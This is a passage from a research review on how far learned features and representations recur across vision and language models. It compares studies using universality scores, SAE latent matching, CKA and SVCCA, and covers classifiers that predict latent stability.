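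For the two ImageNet datasets, the estimated difference is close to zero, but the same approximation gives an interval from about −1.3 to 0.9 standard deviations. With six models in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.8 standard deviations, or about 2.4 after the correction. Only the architecture comparison has a published interval, with ω² between −0.02 and 0.29, so architecture could explain anywhere from none to just over a quarter of the variation.

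Another test compared seven image-and-caption models that had the same architecture and objective but learned from different web datasets. Their universality scores varied less than those of seven models drawn at random from the pool (p = 0.009). Mahner and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of training data matters little. The result does suggest that universality depends little on which large web dataset a model learns from. But the random models differ in architecture and objective as well as data, so the smaller spread also suggests that some of these differences affect universality.

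Narrower training data was more clearly associated with low scores. In four networks with the same architecture and objective, average universality was 0.056 after training on faces, 0.086 on scenes, 0.102 on the varied photographs of OpenImages and 0.106 on ImageNet. Random noise scored 0.030, so the face network was not far above the minimum. A lack of data can't explain its low score, because the face dataset was more than twice the size of ImageNet. However, there was only one network for each dataset, and the test photographs showed objects. Networks trained on faces might share many features that these photographs would never activate.

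The strongest evidence that training can raise universality comes from nine models that developers had trained further to match human judgments of similarity. Universality rose in eight of the nine, from 0.203 to 0.258 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.011 to 0.100 for the increase. This comparison is better controlled than most of the others because it compares each model with its own earlier version. But no control group received a different kind of further training, so the increase may not depend on the human judgments.

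### How the pool affects the score

Universality also depends on which models are in the pool. The 64 ImageNet classifiers make up 40% of it. If a dimension appeared in all of them with a score of 0.84 and in no other model, its universality would be

(63 × 0.84) / 161 = 0.33

This score is well above the median of 0.22, even though the dimension would be specific to one task. A dimension equally consistent across the 25 Taskonomy networks but absent elsewhere would score only 0.13. The Taskonomy networks may therefore score low partly because they are a minority. The ranking of their tasks could have the same cause, since networks that recognize objects have the most in common with the ImageNet classifiers.

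Mahner and colleagues tested how much the ranking of models depends on the pool. Random subsets with a fifth of the models gave nearly the same ranking as the full pool (ρ = 0.97), but these subsets have about the same mix of models as the pool. The ranking changed more when they left out models from the same architecture family (ρ = 0.83). Neither test deliberately changed the balance of objectives or datasets.

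A network's universality score can depend heavily on the pool of models it is compared with. The researchers gave 79 architectures random weights and compared them with the trained networks, which gave an average universality of 0.047. Comparing the untrained networks with each other gave an average of 0.223, higher than the average for trained models. Networks can evidently agree about a set of photographs without having learned anything. Training leads them to agree on different dimensions, so a high score is evidence of shared learning only if the other models in the pool are trained.

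### Why studies disagree about objectives

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, reached a similar conclusion about design choices with a different method. They used three sets of trained networks: 20 that differed only in their seed, 19 with different architectures and nine trained on different tasks. They split each layer's activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then predicted each component's activity on 872 photographs from a weighted sum of another network's activations. They defined a component's universality as the median correlation between its predicted and actual activity, taken across the other networks in its set.

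In all three sets, a few components scored near 1 and most scored near 0. Even networks that differed only in their seed did not share most of their components, which supports the suspicion that 0.84 is too high a ceiling for retrained models. But Chen and Bonner kept every component they could extract, including those that barely varied, so counting components exaggerates how much of a network's activity is unshared. The components with the most variance were usually the most universal, although even some of the top ten scored low. In the 162 models, by contrast, importance had almost no correlation with universality, so how well importance predicts universality may depend on how researchers divide up the activations.

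The most universal components were also the ones that Chen and Bonner could best predict from scans of people's brains. Mahner and colleagues found a related pattern for whole models. A model's average universality correlated with how well the model predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76) and how well it predicted the activity of neurons in a visual area of the macaque brain (0.74). How well a vision model matches human judgments may therefore be a better indicator of how typical its features are than its size or accuracy.

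Chen and Bonner infer that architecture and task only weakly influence the shared representations. But they looked for components that recur across networks with different tasks, which selects the components that task affects least. This method can show that such components exist, but not how much task affects the other components. To measure that, they would have to compare pairs of networks trained on the same task with pairs trained on different tasks.

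Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, seem to contradict both studies. They calculated linear CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. To test whether the pairs most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another, they correlated the two datasets' CKA scores. The average correlation was 0.756. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between supervised models and models trained with captions. Architecture and size seemed to matter less than the training objective.

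Consistency in this sense differs from similarity. Suppose three pairs of models have CKA scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on photographs of animals, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on medical images. The correlation is exactly 1, although the models in each pair are much less alike on the medical images. In the actual data, models trained with captions were the most similar to each other, but self-supervised models were the most consistent. Correlations tend to be higher when the scores cover a wider range. Ciernik and colleagues note that self-supervised objectives vary widely and suggest that this variety may partly explain the models' high consistency.

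Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what each team measured. Suppose every network has 50 dimensions, of which five recur in all networks and 45 depend on the objective. Chen and Bonner would find the five shared dimensions whatever the networks' tasks were. Mahner and colleagues' average score would change with the other 45. The consistency measure would depend on whether the same pairs of models remained the most alike across sets of images. All three teams could report correct results and still draw different conclusions about whether the objective matters.

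The choice of measure doesn't explain everything, because the objective also varied with the training data in the 64 models. All the models trained on the largest datasets had learned from captions, and all those trained on ImageNet-21K were supervised. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. The Taskonomy networks are better evidence for the objective's effect on how much models share, and their results agree with the controlled experiments in which researchers changed only the labels on identical images.

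The relationship between accuracy and similarity can also depend on the test images. Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of models that were both accurate on ImageNet but had low CKA. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, pairs of accurate models were nearly always similar. The lack of correlation between accuracy and universality in the 162 models may therefore not extend to narrower sets of images. Comparing weights instead of activations avoids the dependence on test images. Guth and Ménard did this for convolutional networks in a 2024 workshop paper, *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, and reported common structure in networks trained on different sets of natural images. But weights are harder to compare between architectures as different as a convolutional network and a transformer.

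### What released models cannot settle

Released vision models often learn from the same photographs. Chen and Bonner point out that the networks in their main sets shared training images, so the universal components might come from those images rather than from natural images in general. In a preliminary check of four networks trained on objects, complex scenes, faces and places, they still found a group of strongly shared components. These networks belong to the same family as the four whose average universality ranged from 0.056 to 0.106. The two results are compatible because a network trained on faces can share a few components strongly and still have a low average.

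Developers also copy each other's training recipes. Mahner and colleagues list each model's architecture, objective, task and data, but not its optimizer, length of training or seed. If nearly all the developers used similar optimizers and image processing, features that depend on those choices would look universal. Comparing more released models would not reveal the mistake unless some of them departed from the usual recipe. Many of the 162 models also come from a few families with the same design or data, so they are not 162 independent pieces of evidence.

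Developers mostly release useful models. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of models is biased toward systems suited to tasks that people care about, and that their test images show everyday objects. If networks with unusual features tend to perform badly, most are never released, and released networks will look more alike than trained networks in general. This selection could also hide the effect of accuracy, because a correlation is harder to detect when the least accurate networks are missing. A forecast fitted to released models might therefore work well for the next popular vision model but fail for a network with an unusual design or purpose.

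## Comparisons of released language models

Some developers have released several language models trained with the same recipe and differing only in the random seed. Models from rival companies differ much more, because each company uses its own designs, data and tokenizers. Comparing models across this range shows roughly how much each added difference reduces the agreement between their features.

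### Five runs of one recipe

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur across five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. They then repeated the search after randomly rotating each layer of the other copies, and subtracted the new average from the first. A rotation preserves a layer's information but mixes its neurons together, so the difference measures how much of the correlation depends on matching individual neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5, though they say that no threshold is principled.

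By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium were universal, or about 1.3%. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT2-small, which surprised the researchers. Neurons that recurred in one copy usually recurred in all of them. On average, a universal neuron's best correlation was only 0.105 higher in the most similar copy than in the least similar one. Comparing a model with one other copy would therefore identify most of the neurons that will recur in a third.

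Compared with other neurons in the same layer, universal neurons also had larger weights and a strongly negative bias, so they were inactive on most text and occasionally very active. A neuron that responds to a single feature should behave this way, and many universal neurons did have a clear meaning, such as a particular letter, a preceding comma or medical text. Researchers can measure these properties without a second model, so the properties might help predict which individual features other models will learn. But universal neurons are so rare that most neurons selected by even a good indicator would not be universal. If 90% of universal neurons and 10% of the others had some property, only about 11% of the neurons with that property would be universal.

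The percentages are low because the unit of comparison was the neuron, and later researchers mostly compared SAE latents instead. In Pythia-160M, only about 1.3% of neurons were universal, but latents match across seeds far more often.

### From a Transformer to Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. Attention in a Transformer such as Pythia can access every earlier token, whereas Mamba updates a fixed-size summary, called its state, at each token. Both models were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, and use the same tokenizer, so architecture is the main known difference.

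Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. For every Pythia latent, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the latent whose activity correlated most with it over a million tokens. They repeated the search on a Pythia trained from a different seed, and on a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia, which gives the stability ceiling.

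| Where they searched for partners | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| Pythia with a different seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random latents with the same sparsity | Below about 0.2 |

Retraining the model from a new seed lowered the average by 0.081, and changing the architecture as well lowered it by only another 0.044. If we take 0.196 as the chance baseline, the corrected agreement is 0.87 between seeds and 0.80 between architectures. For more than 60% of Pythia's latents, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best correlation in the second Pythia. Neurons again matched much less well, with an average of 0.291 between the two architectures.

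Changing the architecture may lower the average by more than 0.044, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore offered twice as many candidates. The average also depends on the direction of the search. When Wang and colleagues started from Mamba's latents and looked for matches in Pythia, the average was 0.74, slightly higher than between the two Pythias. They attribute this to Mamba having more layers of simple features, which are easy to match. For RWKV, a hybrid of a recurrent network and a Transformer, the average was 0.61 when the search started from Pythia's latents and only 0.49 when it started from RWKV's. A forecast for a pair of models therefore has to specify which model's features are being matched to the other's.

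Simpler features had closer matches across models. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each latent from the texts that activated it most. Latents with correlations near 1 typically responded to a single token, and correlations fell as complexity rose. Most latents with correlations below 0.2 had no discernible meaning. The same trend appeared between the two Pythia seeds, so it isn't specific to comparisons between architectures. It suggests that a latent for French, which would respond to thousands of different words, should correlate less well across models than a latent for one punctuation mark.

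However, a lower correlation doesn't prove that the feature is missing, because two latents for the same theme may respond most strongly to different examples of it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture.

Wang and colleagues also tested the strongest universality claim for one behavior, namely that Mamba and Transformers produce it by the same mechanism. When a text contains a pair of tokens A B and later A again, language models tend to predict B. In Transformers, one attention head records at B's position that A came before it, and a second head uses that record to find B when A returns. To see how Mamba does this, they replaced the value of one internal component at a time with its value from a run on slightly different text. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score for B by 8 to 10 points, while replacing it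 in most other layers had little effect.

Mamba uses the same general algorithm, combining A with B and retrieving the combination later. But it writes the information into its state one token late, at the position after B, and Wang and colleagues don't know why. A forecast that Mamba would work the same way would have been right about the algorithm but wrong about which position holds the information.

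### Different sizes and generations

In a later version of their study, Lan and colleagues compared eight pairs of models, some of different sizes and some from successive generations of one family. They used two scores to compare how the paired latents are arranged in each model. SVCCA drops minor directions and then applies canonical correlation analysis, which allows for stretching as well as rotation. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether latents that are far apart in one model have partners that are far apart in the other.

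Middle layers were the most similar. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195, though this was also far above chance. A rotation preserves all distances, so the low RSA suggests that the larger model's features are not just a rotated copy of the smaller one's. If so, transferring steering vectors between these models would require a map that can also stretch the space.

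These scores describe a selected minority of latents. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs whose strongest examples had no word in common, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. About 20% of pairs typically remained, but only 7% did in a comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, where SVCCA was 0.3. The 20% is not a recurrence rate, because some of the excluded latents may have had good matches. The correlations also came from small samples, only 22,500 tokens for Gemma, so they are unreliable for rare latents.

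Lan and colleagues also scored groups of latents with related meanings.

| Group | Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Time | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.66 |

All the groups scored significantly higher than random pairings of the same latents, except countries in Gemma, where the p-value was 0.07. But the order of the groups in one column is only weakly related to their order in the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.1. Some groups contain only 20 to 50 latents, so the scores are noisy. On this evidence, knowing that a latent concerns countries rather than emotions would not help to predict how well its neighborhood is preserved across another pair of models.

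### One dictionary for four families

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single list of latents for four models from different developers (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B) instead of matching separate lists. The models have different tokenizers, so the researchers cut each text into the shortest windows that lined up across all four tokenizers and compared activations at the end of each window. In 93% of cases, the window was a single token in every model.

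Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same 32,768 latents. In half the training steps, the four models' codes together determine which 128 latents are active, and in the other half, one randomly chosen model's code does. The training objective also favors codes computed from one model that can reconstruct the activations of the other three.

Sharing the list reduced accuracy only slightly. The shared SAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average when each model selected its own latents, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on each model separately. When Ognev and colleagues replaced a model's activations with the shared SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted nearly as well as with a separate SAE, but its predictions differed more from the original model's (a KL divergence of 0.330 instead of 0.274).

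Given the same text, the four models independently selected about 59 of the same 128 latents, compared with about three expected by chance. These shared latents alone explained 72.5% of the variance. The same number of each model's strongest latents explained 74.6%, so the shared latents contain most of the information that matters for reconstruction.

The activity of a shared latent had a median correlation of 0.785 between models. For SAEs trained separately and matched afterward, the median was about 0.43, even though each latent could be paired with its best match. Two SAEs trained separately on the same Qwen3 model reached 0.77. The gap between 0.43 and 0.785 may arise because separate SAEs divide the same information differently, which would hide real agreement, or because joint training creates agreement. Both probably contribute. In an earlier and shorter experiment, removing the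 reward for reconstructing other models lowered the median from 0.874 to 0.698.

Ognev and colleagues then froze the finished dictionary and attached new models by training only a new encoder and decoder for each. They left out each of the four models in turn, trained on the remaining three and attached the fourth. The attached model's reconstruction was always within 3% of its own separate SAE's. Qwen3.5-2B, which uses linear attention instead of ordinary attention in three of every four blocks, did about as well. These results are good evidence for the shared-subspace claim, that the new models contain the same information in a form a simple map can recover. They are weaker evidence that each latent is a natural unit in the new model, because the new encoder learns to reproduce the original models' selections of latents. Attaching a network with random weights would show how much of the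 fit comes from the encoder's flexibility.

Few latents seemed specific to one model. Of the latents that at least one model used on more than 0.1% of tokens, 79% were used by all four models and 8% by only one. Many latents looked specific to one model because the sample was small. When the researchers increased the sample from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, only 22% of the latents that had looked specific to one model still did, while 92% of those common to all four remained so. Confirming that a model lacks a feature therefore requires a larger sample than confirming that it has one.

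The latents' effects on the models' outputs varied more between models than the contexts that activated them did. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each latent influences what a model writes, and these scores had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. They conclude that the models share much of a latent's meaning but only part of its function.

### Similar representations and different abilities

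*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can represent text in similar ways without being good at the same tasks. In released Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models, similarity between the families rose with size on the nearest-neighbor score that Huh and colleagues used, but it did not predict what the models could do.

Chen and colleagues explain their result by the models' memory. A Transformer's memory grows with the text, while Mamba's state stays the same size. Both might represent Newton and apples as closely related, but only the Transformer could still retrieve an exact word from far back in its context. In a separate experiment with small models, a network with a memory of 64 numbers failed at exact retrieval 99.4% of the time, and adding one attention layer reduced the errors to zero. Chen and colleagues note that the extra layer also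 increased the memory, so the two networks were not matched in memory size. They classify their result on released models as observational, although the Pythia and Mamba models at least share their training text and tokenizer.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) make a broader claim about reasoning. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 16 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They then calculated linear CKA between models, using the activations at the last token of each problem, before the models wrote anything. The main results cover 14 of the models, which form 91 pairs.

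The researchers divided each model's layers at the point where a linear probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Models were also more alike on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics showed the opposite pattern (0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones), and the difference was negligible for common sense.

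The high scores are hard to interpret because they are raw CKA values on small samples. On the 201 hard problems, two unrelated layers of 2,048 neurons would score about 0.91 if their activations were Gaussian noise, though the baseline for real activations should be lower. Usama and Chang also found that language models with random weights, like the untrained vision networks, were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612.

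The fall to 0.274 is more informative because both numbers come from the same models and problems. Usama and Chang take it to mean that models encode problems similarly but reason about them differently. A simpler possible explanation is that late layers at the last token prepare the first token of the answer, and models with different tokenizers and styles may begin their answers differently even if they reason alike. Testing the claim about reasoning would require comparing the intermediate steps that lead to an answer.

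Their causal test has a similar weakness. A probe trained on one model predicted with 66% accuracy whether another would answer correctly, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. The probe had therefore found little information to remove. Removing the directions it relied on changed at most 5.5% of answers, which is weak evidence for their conclusion that models share this information but barely use it.

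### Patterns across the comparisons

| Study | What differed | Measure | Result | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Seed | Universal neurons | 1.3% in GPT2-medium, 4.2% in GPT2-small | Chance already subtracted |
| Wang and colleagues | Seed and architecture | Average best correlation of latents | 0.681 | 0.806 for SAEs on one model |
| Lan and colleagues | Size, within Gemma 2 | SVCCA of selected latents | 0.70 in the middle layers | 0.009 for random pairs |
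| Ognev and colleagues | Developer, data and tokenizer | Median best correlation of separate latents | 0.43 | 0.77 for SAEs on one model |
| Usama and Chang | Developer, data, tokenizer and size | Linear CKA | 0.875 in earlier layers, 0.274 in later ones | 0.864 for untrained models |

The effect of architecture appears modest when the text and tokenizer stay the same. Pythia's latents reached 84% of their ceiling in Mamba, while separately trained latents from different developers' models reached about 56% of theirs. Differences in data and tokenizers might explain this gap, but Ognev and colleagues also searched only one late layer of each model, whereas Wang and colleagues searched every layer. The type of SAE is a less likely explanation, because Pythia's latents reached 89% of their ceiling in Mamba with TopK SAEs, the type Ognev and colleagues used.

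Model size has no consistent effect. When Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with 2.8-billion-parameter models, the average correlation rose from 0.681 to 0.792. The ceiling also rose, from 0.806 to 0.878, so much of the increase may come from more stable SAEs. The correlation still rose from 84% to 90% of the ceiling, which fits the capacity hypothesis. But the larger GPT-2 model had a smaller share of universal neurons than the smaller one.

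Which layers are most similar depends on what researchers measure. Wang and colleagues found the highest correlations in early layers, and matching latents were usually at the same relative depth, so layer 5 of Pythia's 12 tended to match layer 10 of Mamba's 24. Lan and colleagues found no significant similarity in the first layer and the most in the middle. Both findings can be right because two latents that respond to the same comma can be active at the same moments even if their directions have unrelated neighbors. One set of pairs in Lan and colleagues' study had an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03. Late layers scored lower in both studies, as they did in the comparison of 16 models. But the last layers were the most alike in the GPT-2 models that Roeder and colleagues compared. Those models shared a tokenizer and a training set, which may explain the difference.

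Simple features are the safest kind to expect different language models to share. This seems to contradict the last layers of vision models, where features tied to object categories recurred most. But a word is already a category in text, so a latent for one word may be closer to a vision model's feature for dogs than to its feature for edges.

The evidence on rare features is mixed. In SharedSAE, the few latents with almost no correlation between models were active a median of 76 times in 300,000 tokens, compared with 1,359 times for latents with correlations above 0.5. This fits the finding that models trained from different seeds differ most on rare tokens. Yet the universal neurons in GPT-2 were active less often than their neighbors, probably because a neuron that mixes several features is active whenever any of them appears. Low activity can therefore be a sign of a clean feature in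 a neuron, even though it can be a sign of an unreliable one in a latent. Neither study shows what would happen to a French latent, because Ognev and colleagues used English text and neither study varied the amount of French in the training data.

### Shared text, tokenizers and teachers

Language models from different developers are less independent than they appear. Most learn from text collected from the web, so two companies' training sets may contain many of the same documents. Li, Vu and colleagues showed in small models that shared examples usually raise CKA. Agreement between Llama and Qwen could therefore come partly from common documents, and a rule fitted to such models might overestimate how much they share with a model trained mainly on different text, such as medical records. Developers seldom publish their full training data, so researchers usually can't measure the overlap.

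Tokenizers bias which pairs of models get compared. Wang and colleagues and Lan and colleagues chose models that share a tokenizer so that they could compare activations token by token. Single-token features recur most reliably in such pairs, and they should be the most affected when the tokenizer changes, because a model that splits a word into three pieces has no single token for it. SharedSAE uses windows to compare models with different tokenizers. The few alignments that failed were mostly in scripts such as Khmer and Lao or in very long numbers, so the method is least tested on the text where tokenizers differ most.

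Distillation links models more directly, by training a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher. These probabilities give the student much more information than the text alone. Google trained both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B this way, and the SVCCA of 0.70 comes from this pair. Their similarity might reflect what they learned from a teacher rather than what each network would find in text on its own. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues, which links output probabilities to last-layer activations, gives one reason to expect this. Some developers also train on text written by other companies' models, often without saying so. A forecast would need this history as an input, but many models' documentation omits it.

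None of these comparisons covers closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the weights private. Every measure used here requires activations, but outsiders receive only text and sometimes a few output probabilities. Comparing outputs is a poor substitute because models can behave alike and still differ internally. Evidence about the most capable closed models would have to come from their developers, who could run the same inputs through two of their own models and publish the similarity scores without releasing either model.

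## Predictors fitted to data so far

Most results so far describe networks that researchers had already measured. Mahner and colleagues found that category content correlates with universality in vision models, and Gurnee and colleagues found that recurring GPT-2 neurons have distinctive weights. Neither team turned its finding into a rule and tested it on networks left out of the analysis. This test matters for forecasting because a rule can fit the data it came from and fail on new data. The few teams that have run such tests mostly predicted something other than whether a feature recurs in another model.

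### Predicting which latents recur in another SAE

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could predict from a single SAE which of its latents would reappear in an SAE trained from another seed. They trained three TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, each with 8,192 latents, of which 64 could be active on any token. All three were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

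The researchers then took one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other two, using the cosine threshold of 0.7 from Gerasimov and colleagues. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both and unstable if it had a match in neither. They left out latents with a match in only one and latents active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million test tokens.

For each remaining latent, they calculated six statistics from the anchor SAE alone:

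- Activation frequency is the share of tokens on which the latent is active.
- Mean activation is its average strength when active.
- Neighbor crowding is the average cosine between its direction and the ten closest directions in the same SAE.
- Reconstruction contribution is how much the SAE's error grows when the latent is set to zero, averaged over the tokens on which it is active.
- Encoder norm is the length of the latent's vector of encoder weights.
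- Encoder bias is the constant that the encoder adds before choosing the active latents.

They converted each statistic to a z-score, meaning its distance from the average in standard deviations, and combined the six with a logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₆z₆))

The score runs from 0 to 1. Lim and colleagues chose the weights w that best separate stable latents from unstable ones. They fitted the weights on four-fifths of the latents and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every latent had been in the test set once.

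They measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one. Suppose three stable latents score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unstable ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The stable latent scores higher in five of the six stable-unstable pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be misleading here because a rule that called every latent stable would be right for the 76% of labeled latents that were stable, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

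With all six statistics the AUROC was 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone.

| Statistic | AUROC alone | Loss when removed from the six |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor crowding | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Encoder norm | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |

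Neighbor crowding was the best single predictor, though the full classifier relied on mean activation just as much. Reconstruction contribution predicted well on its own but added almost nothing to the other five predictors, so it must largely contain the same information. When each SAE could use 256 latents per token, only 3.4% of latents were stable and the AUROC fell to 0.708.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on all latents, because the excluded ones are the hardest to classify. A latent with an 80% chance of recurring in any one SAE has a 64% chance of counting as stable, a 4% chance of counting as unstable and a 32% chance of being excluded. When Lim and colleagues used four comparison SAEs instead of two, the AUROC for crowding rose from 0.812 to 0.857. Cleaner labels could explain the rise, but so could excluding more of the latents that recur in only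 some SAEs.

A forecaster also could not use the scores directly as probabilities. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would stay the same if every score were halved. Lim and colleagues gave the stable and unstable groups equal total weight in the fit, so if 76% of latents are stable, a latent with a score of 0.5 has about a 76% chance of being stable.

### Transfer to other models

The more demanding test was to fit the classifier on Pythia-70m and apply it to SAEs trained on other models. Gerasimov and colleagues had already trained a classifier on the latents' direction vectors. That classifier worked about as well on a new seed as on the original one, but it can't be applied to a model with a different number of dimensions. The six statistics avoid this problem because each is a single number in any model.

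Lim and colleagues compared z-scores calculated with the averages and standard deviations from Pythia-70m to z-scores calculated with those of the new model. The ceiling in the table is the AUROC of a classifier fitted on the new model's own labels.

| New model | Pythia-70m scaling | New model's scaling | Ceiling | Frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.571 |
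| Pythia-410m | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.556 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.414 | 0.772 | 0.823 | 0.494 |

The predictor performed almost as well when transferred within the Pythia family. On GPT-2 small, its ranking was worse than random with the old scaling. Reconstruction contribution is a squared error in the model's own units, and its spread was 142 times as large in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70m, so it outweighed the other five statistics. Rescaling fixed most of this and required no stability labels from GPT-2. A forecast fitted to several model families would have the same problem with any input that depends on the size of a model's activations.

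Transfer from early to late training was much weaker. A classifier fitted on SAEs after 50 million training tokens had an AUROC of 0.697 on the same SAEs after a billion, and rescaling reduced it to 0.630. The statistics were more predictive at the early checkpoint, where Lim and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.937 when they both fitted and tested the classifier there. But only 15% of the labeled latents were stable then, and the classifier weights that identified them worked poorly on the later SAEs.

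### Why crowded latents recur more often

In Pythia and GPT-2, more crowded latents were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because training should find an isolated direction with every seed but could divide a crowded region differently each time. The artificial plane that Gerasimov and colleagues built fits that expectation, since its features were probably the most crowded and recurred least.

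Crowding and stability both depend on cosines, so the link between them could be purely geometric. Lim and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the comparison SAE, which keeps its directions equally crowded but destroys any correspondence with the anchor. No latent then had a match above 0.7, so they labeled the same proportion of latents stable as before, choosing those with the closest matches. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (AUROC 0.501).

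The rotation doesn't rule out false matches in crowded regions. If both SAEs have many latents in the same region, a latent there could pass the threshold by matching a neighbor of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched latents were active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best. Agreement was also higher among the most crowded tenth of latents (0.95) than among the most isolated tenth (0.87). These results are good evidence that most of the matches are real.

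The reason crowding helps is less clear. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts, which every SAE has to represent, and that isolated latents may be left over from random initialization. These leftover latents alone might explain much of the effect. Among 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the ten closest to any given direction have an average cosine with it of only about 0.15. A latent that training has barely moved would therefore look isolated, and it would have no counterpart in another SAE. This would also explain why prediction was easiest after 50 million tokens, when more latents were presumably still close to where they started. Measuring how far each latent had moved from its starting direction would test this explanation.

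### What the classifier does not predict

The classifier predicts whether a latent recurs between SAEs trained on the same model, not whether a feature recurs between models. To test transfer, Lim and colleagues trained the classifier on latents from Pythia-70m, then used it to predict which Pythia-160m latents would reappear in another SAE trained on Pythia-160m. They never matched latents between the two models.

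For the French latent to have a match in model B, B has to have learned the feature and B's SAE has to find it. If the probability that B has learned the feature is 0.8, and the probability that its SAE then finds it is 0.9, the probability of a match is 0.72. The classifier helps estimate only the second probability. It could still be useful for removing unreliable latents before comparing models, which would avoid training several SAEs on each model.

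### Activation frequency

The case for activation frequency as a predictor comes from *Position*, by Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025). They trained TopK SAEs from different seeds on Pythia-160M, paired the latents one to one, and grouped the pairs by how often they were active.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
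| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

The lowest and highest groups together contain only 1% of the latents, so the rise from 0.514 to 0.964 makes the effect look stronger than it is for most latents. Across the three middle groups, the average rises by about 0.15, which is less than the standard deviation within any of them. This small rise is consistent with the weak AUROC of 0.610 in the later study. Lim and colleagues also required at least 100 activations in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 per million, which would exclude everything in the two rarest groups here. Frequency may therefore be a better predictor for rare latents than their test suggests.

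Song and colleagues attribute the effect to the limited number of latents in an SAE. They created artificial data with 800 true features in ten equal groups, some much more common than others, and trained SAEs with only 80 latents. The number of latents each group received was roughly proportional to p^1.4, where p is how common the group is. With the frequencies they used, this formula gives about 38 latents to the most common group and one or two to the rarest. An SAE can't fully represent 80 features with two latents, so SAEs trained from different seeds approximate them differently.

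In the French example, a latent active on all French text would be active 10,000 times per million tokens if French made up 1% of the text, and 1,000 times if it made up 0.1%. According to the table, its expected similarity between seeds would fall only from 0.888 to 0.837. Finer French latents, such as those for slang or dialogue, would be at greater risk. If real data behave like the artificial data, cutting French text tenfold would leave about 1/25 as many French latents in total. B's SAE could lack these latents even if model B still had the features, so a study of rare topics would need to train its SAEs on enough examples of those topics.

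### How often a fact must appear

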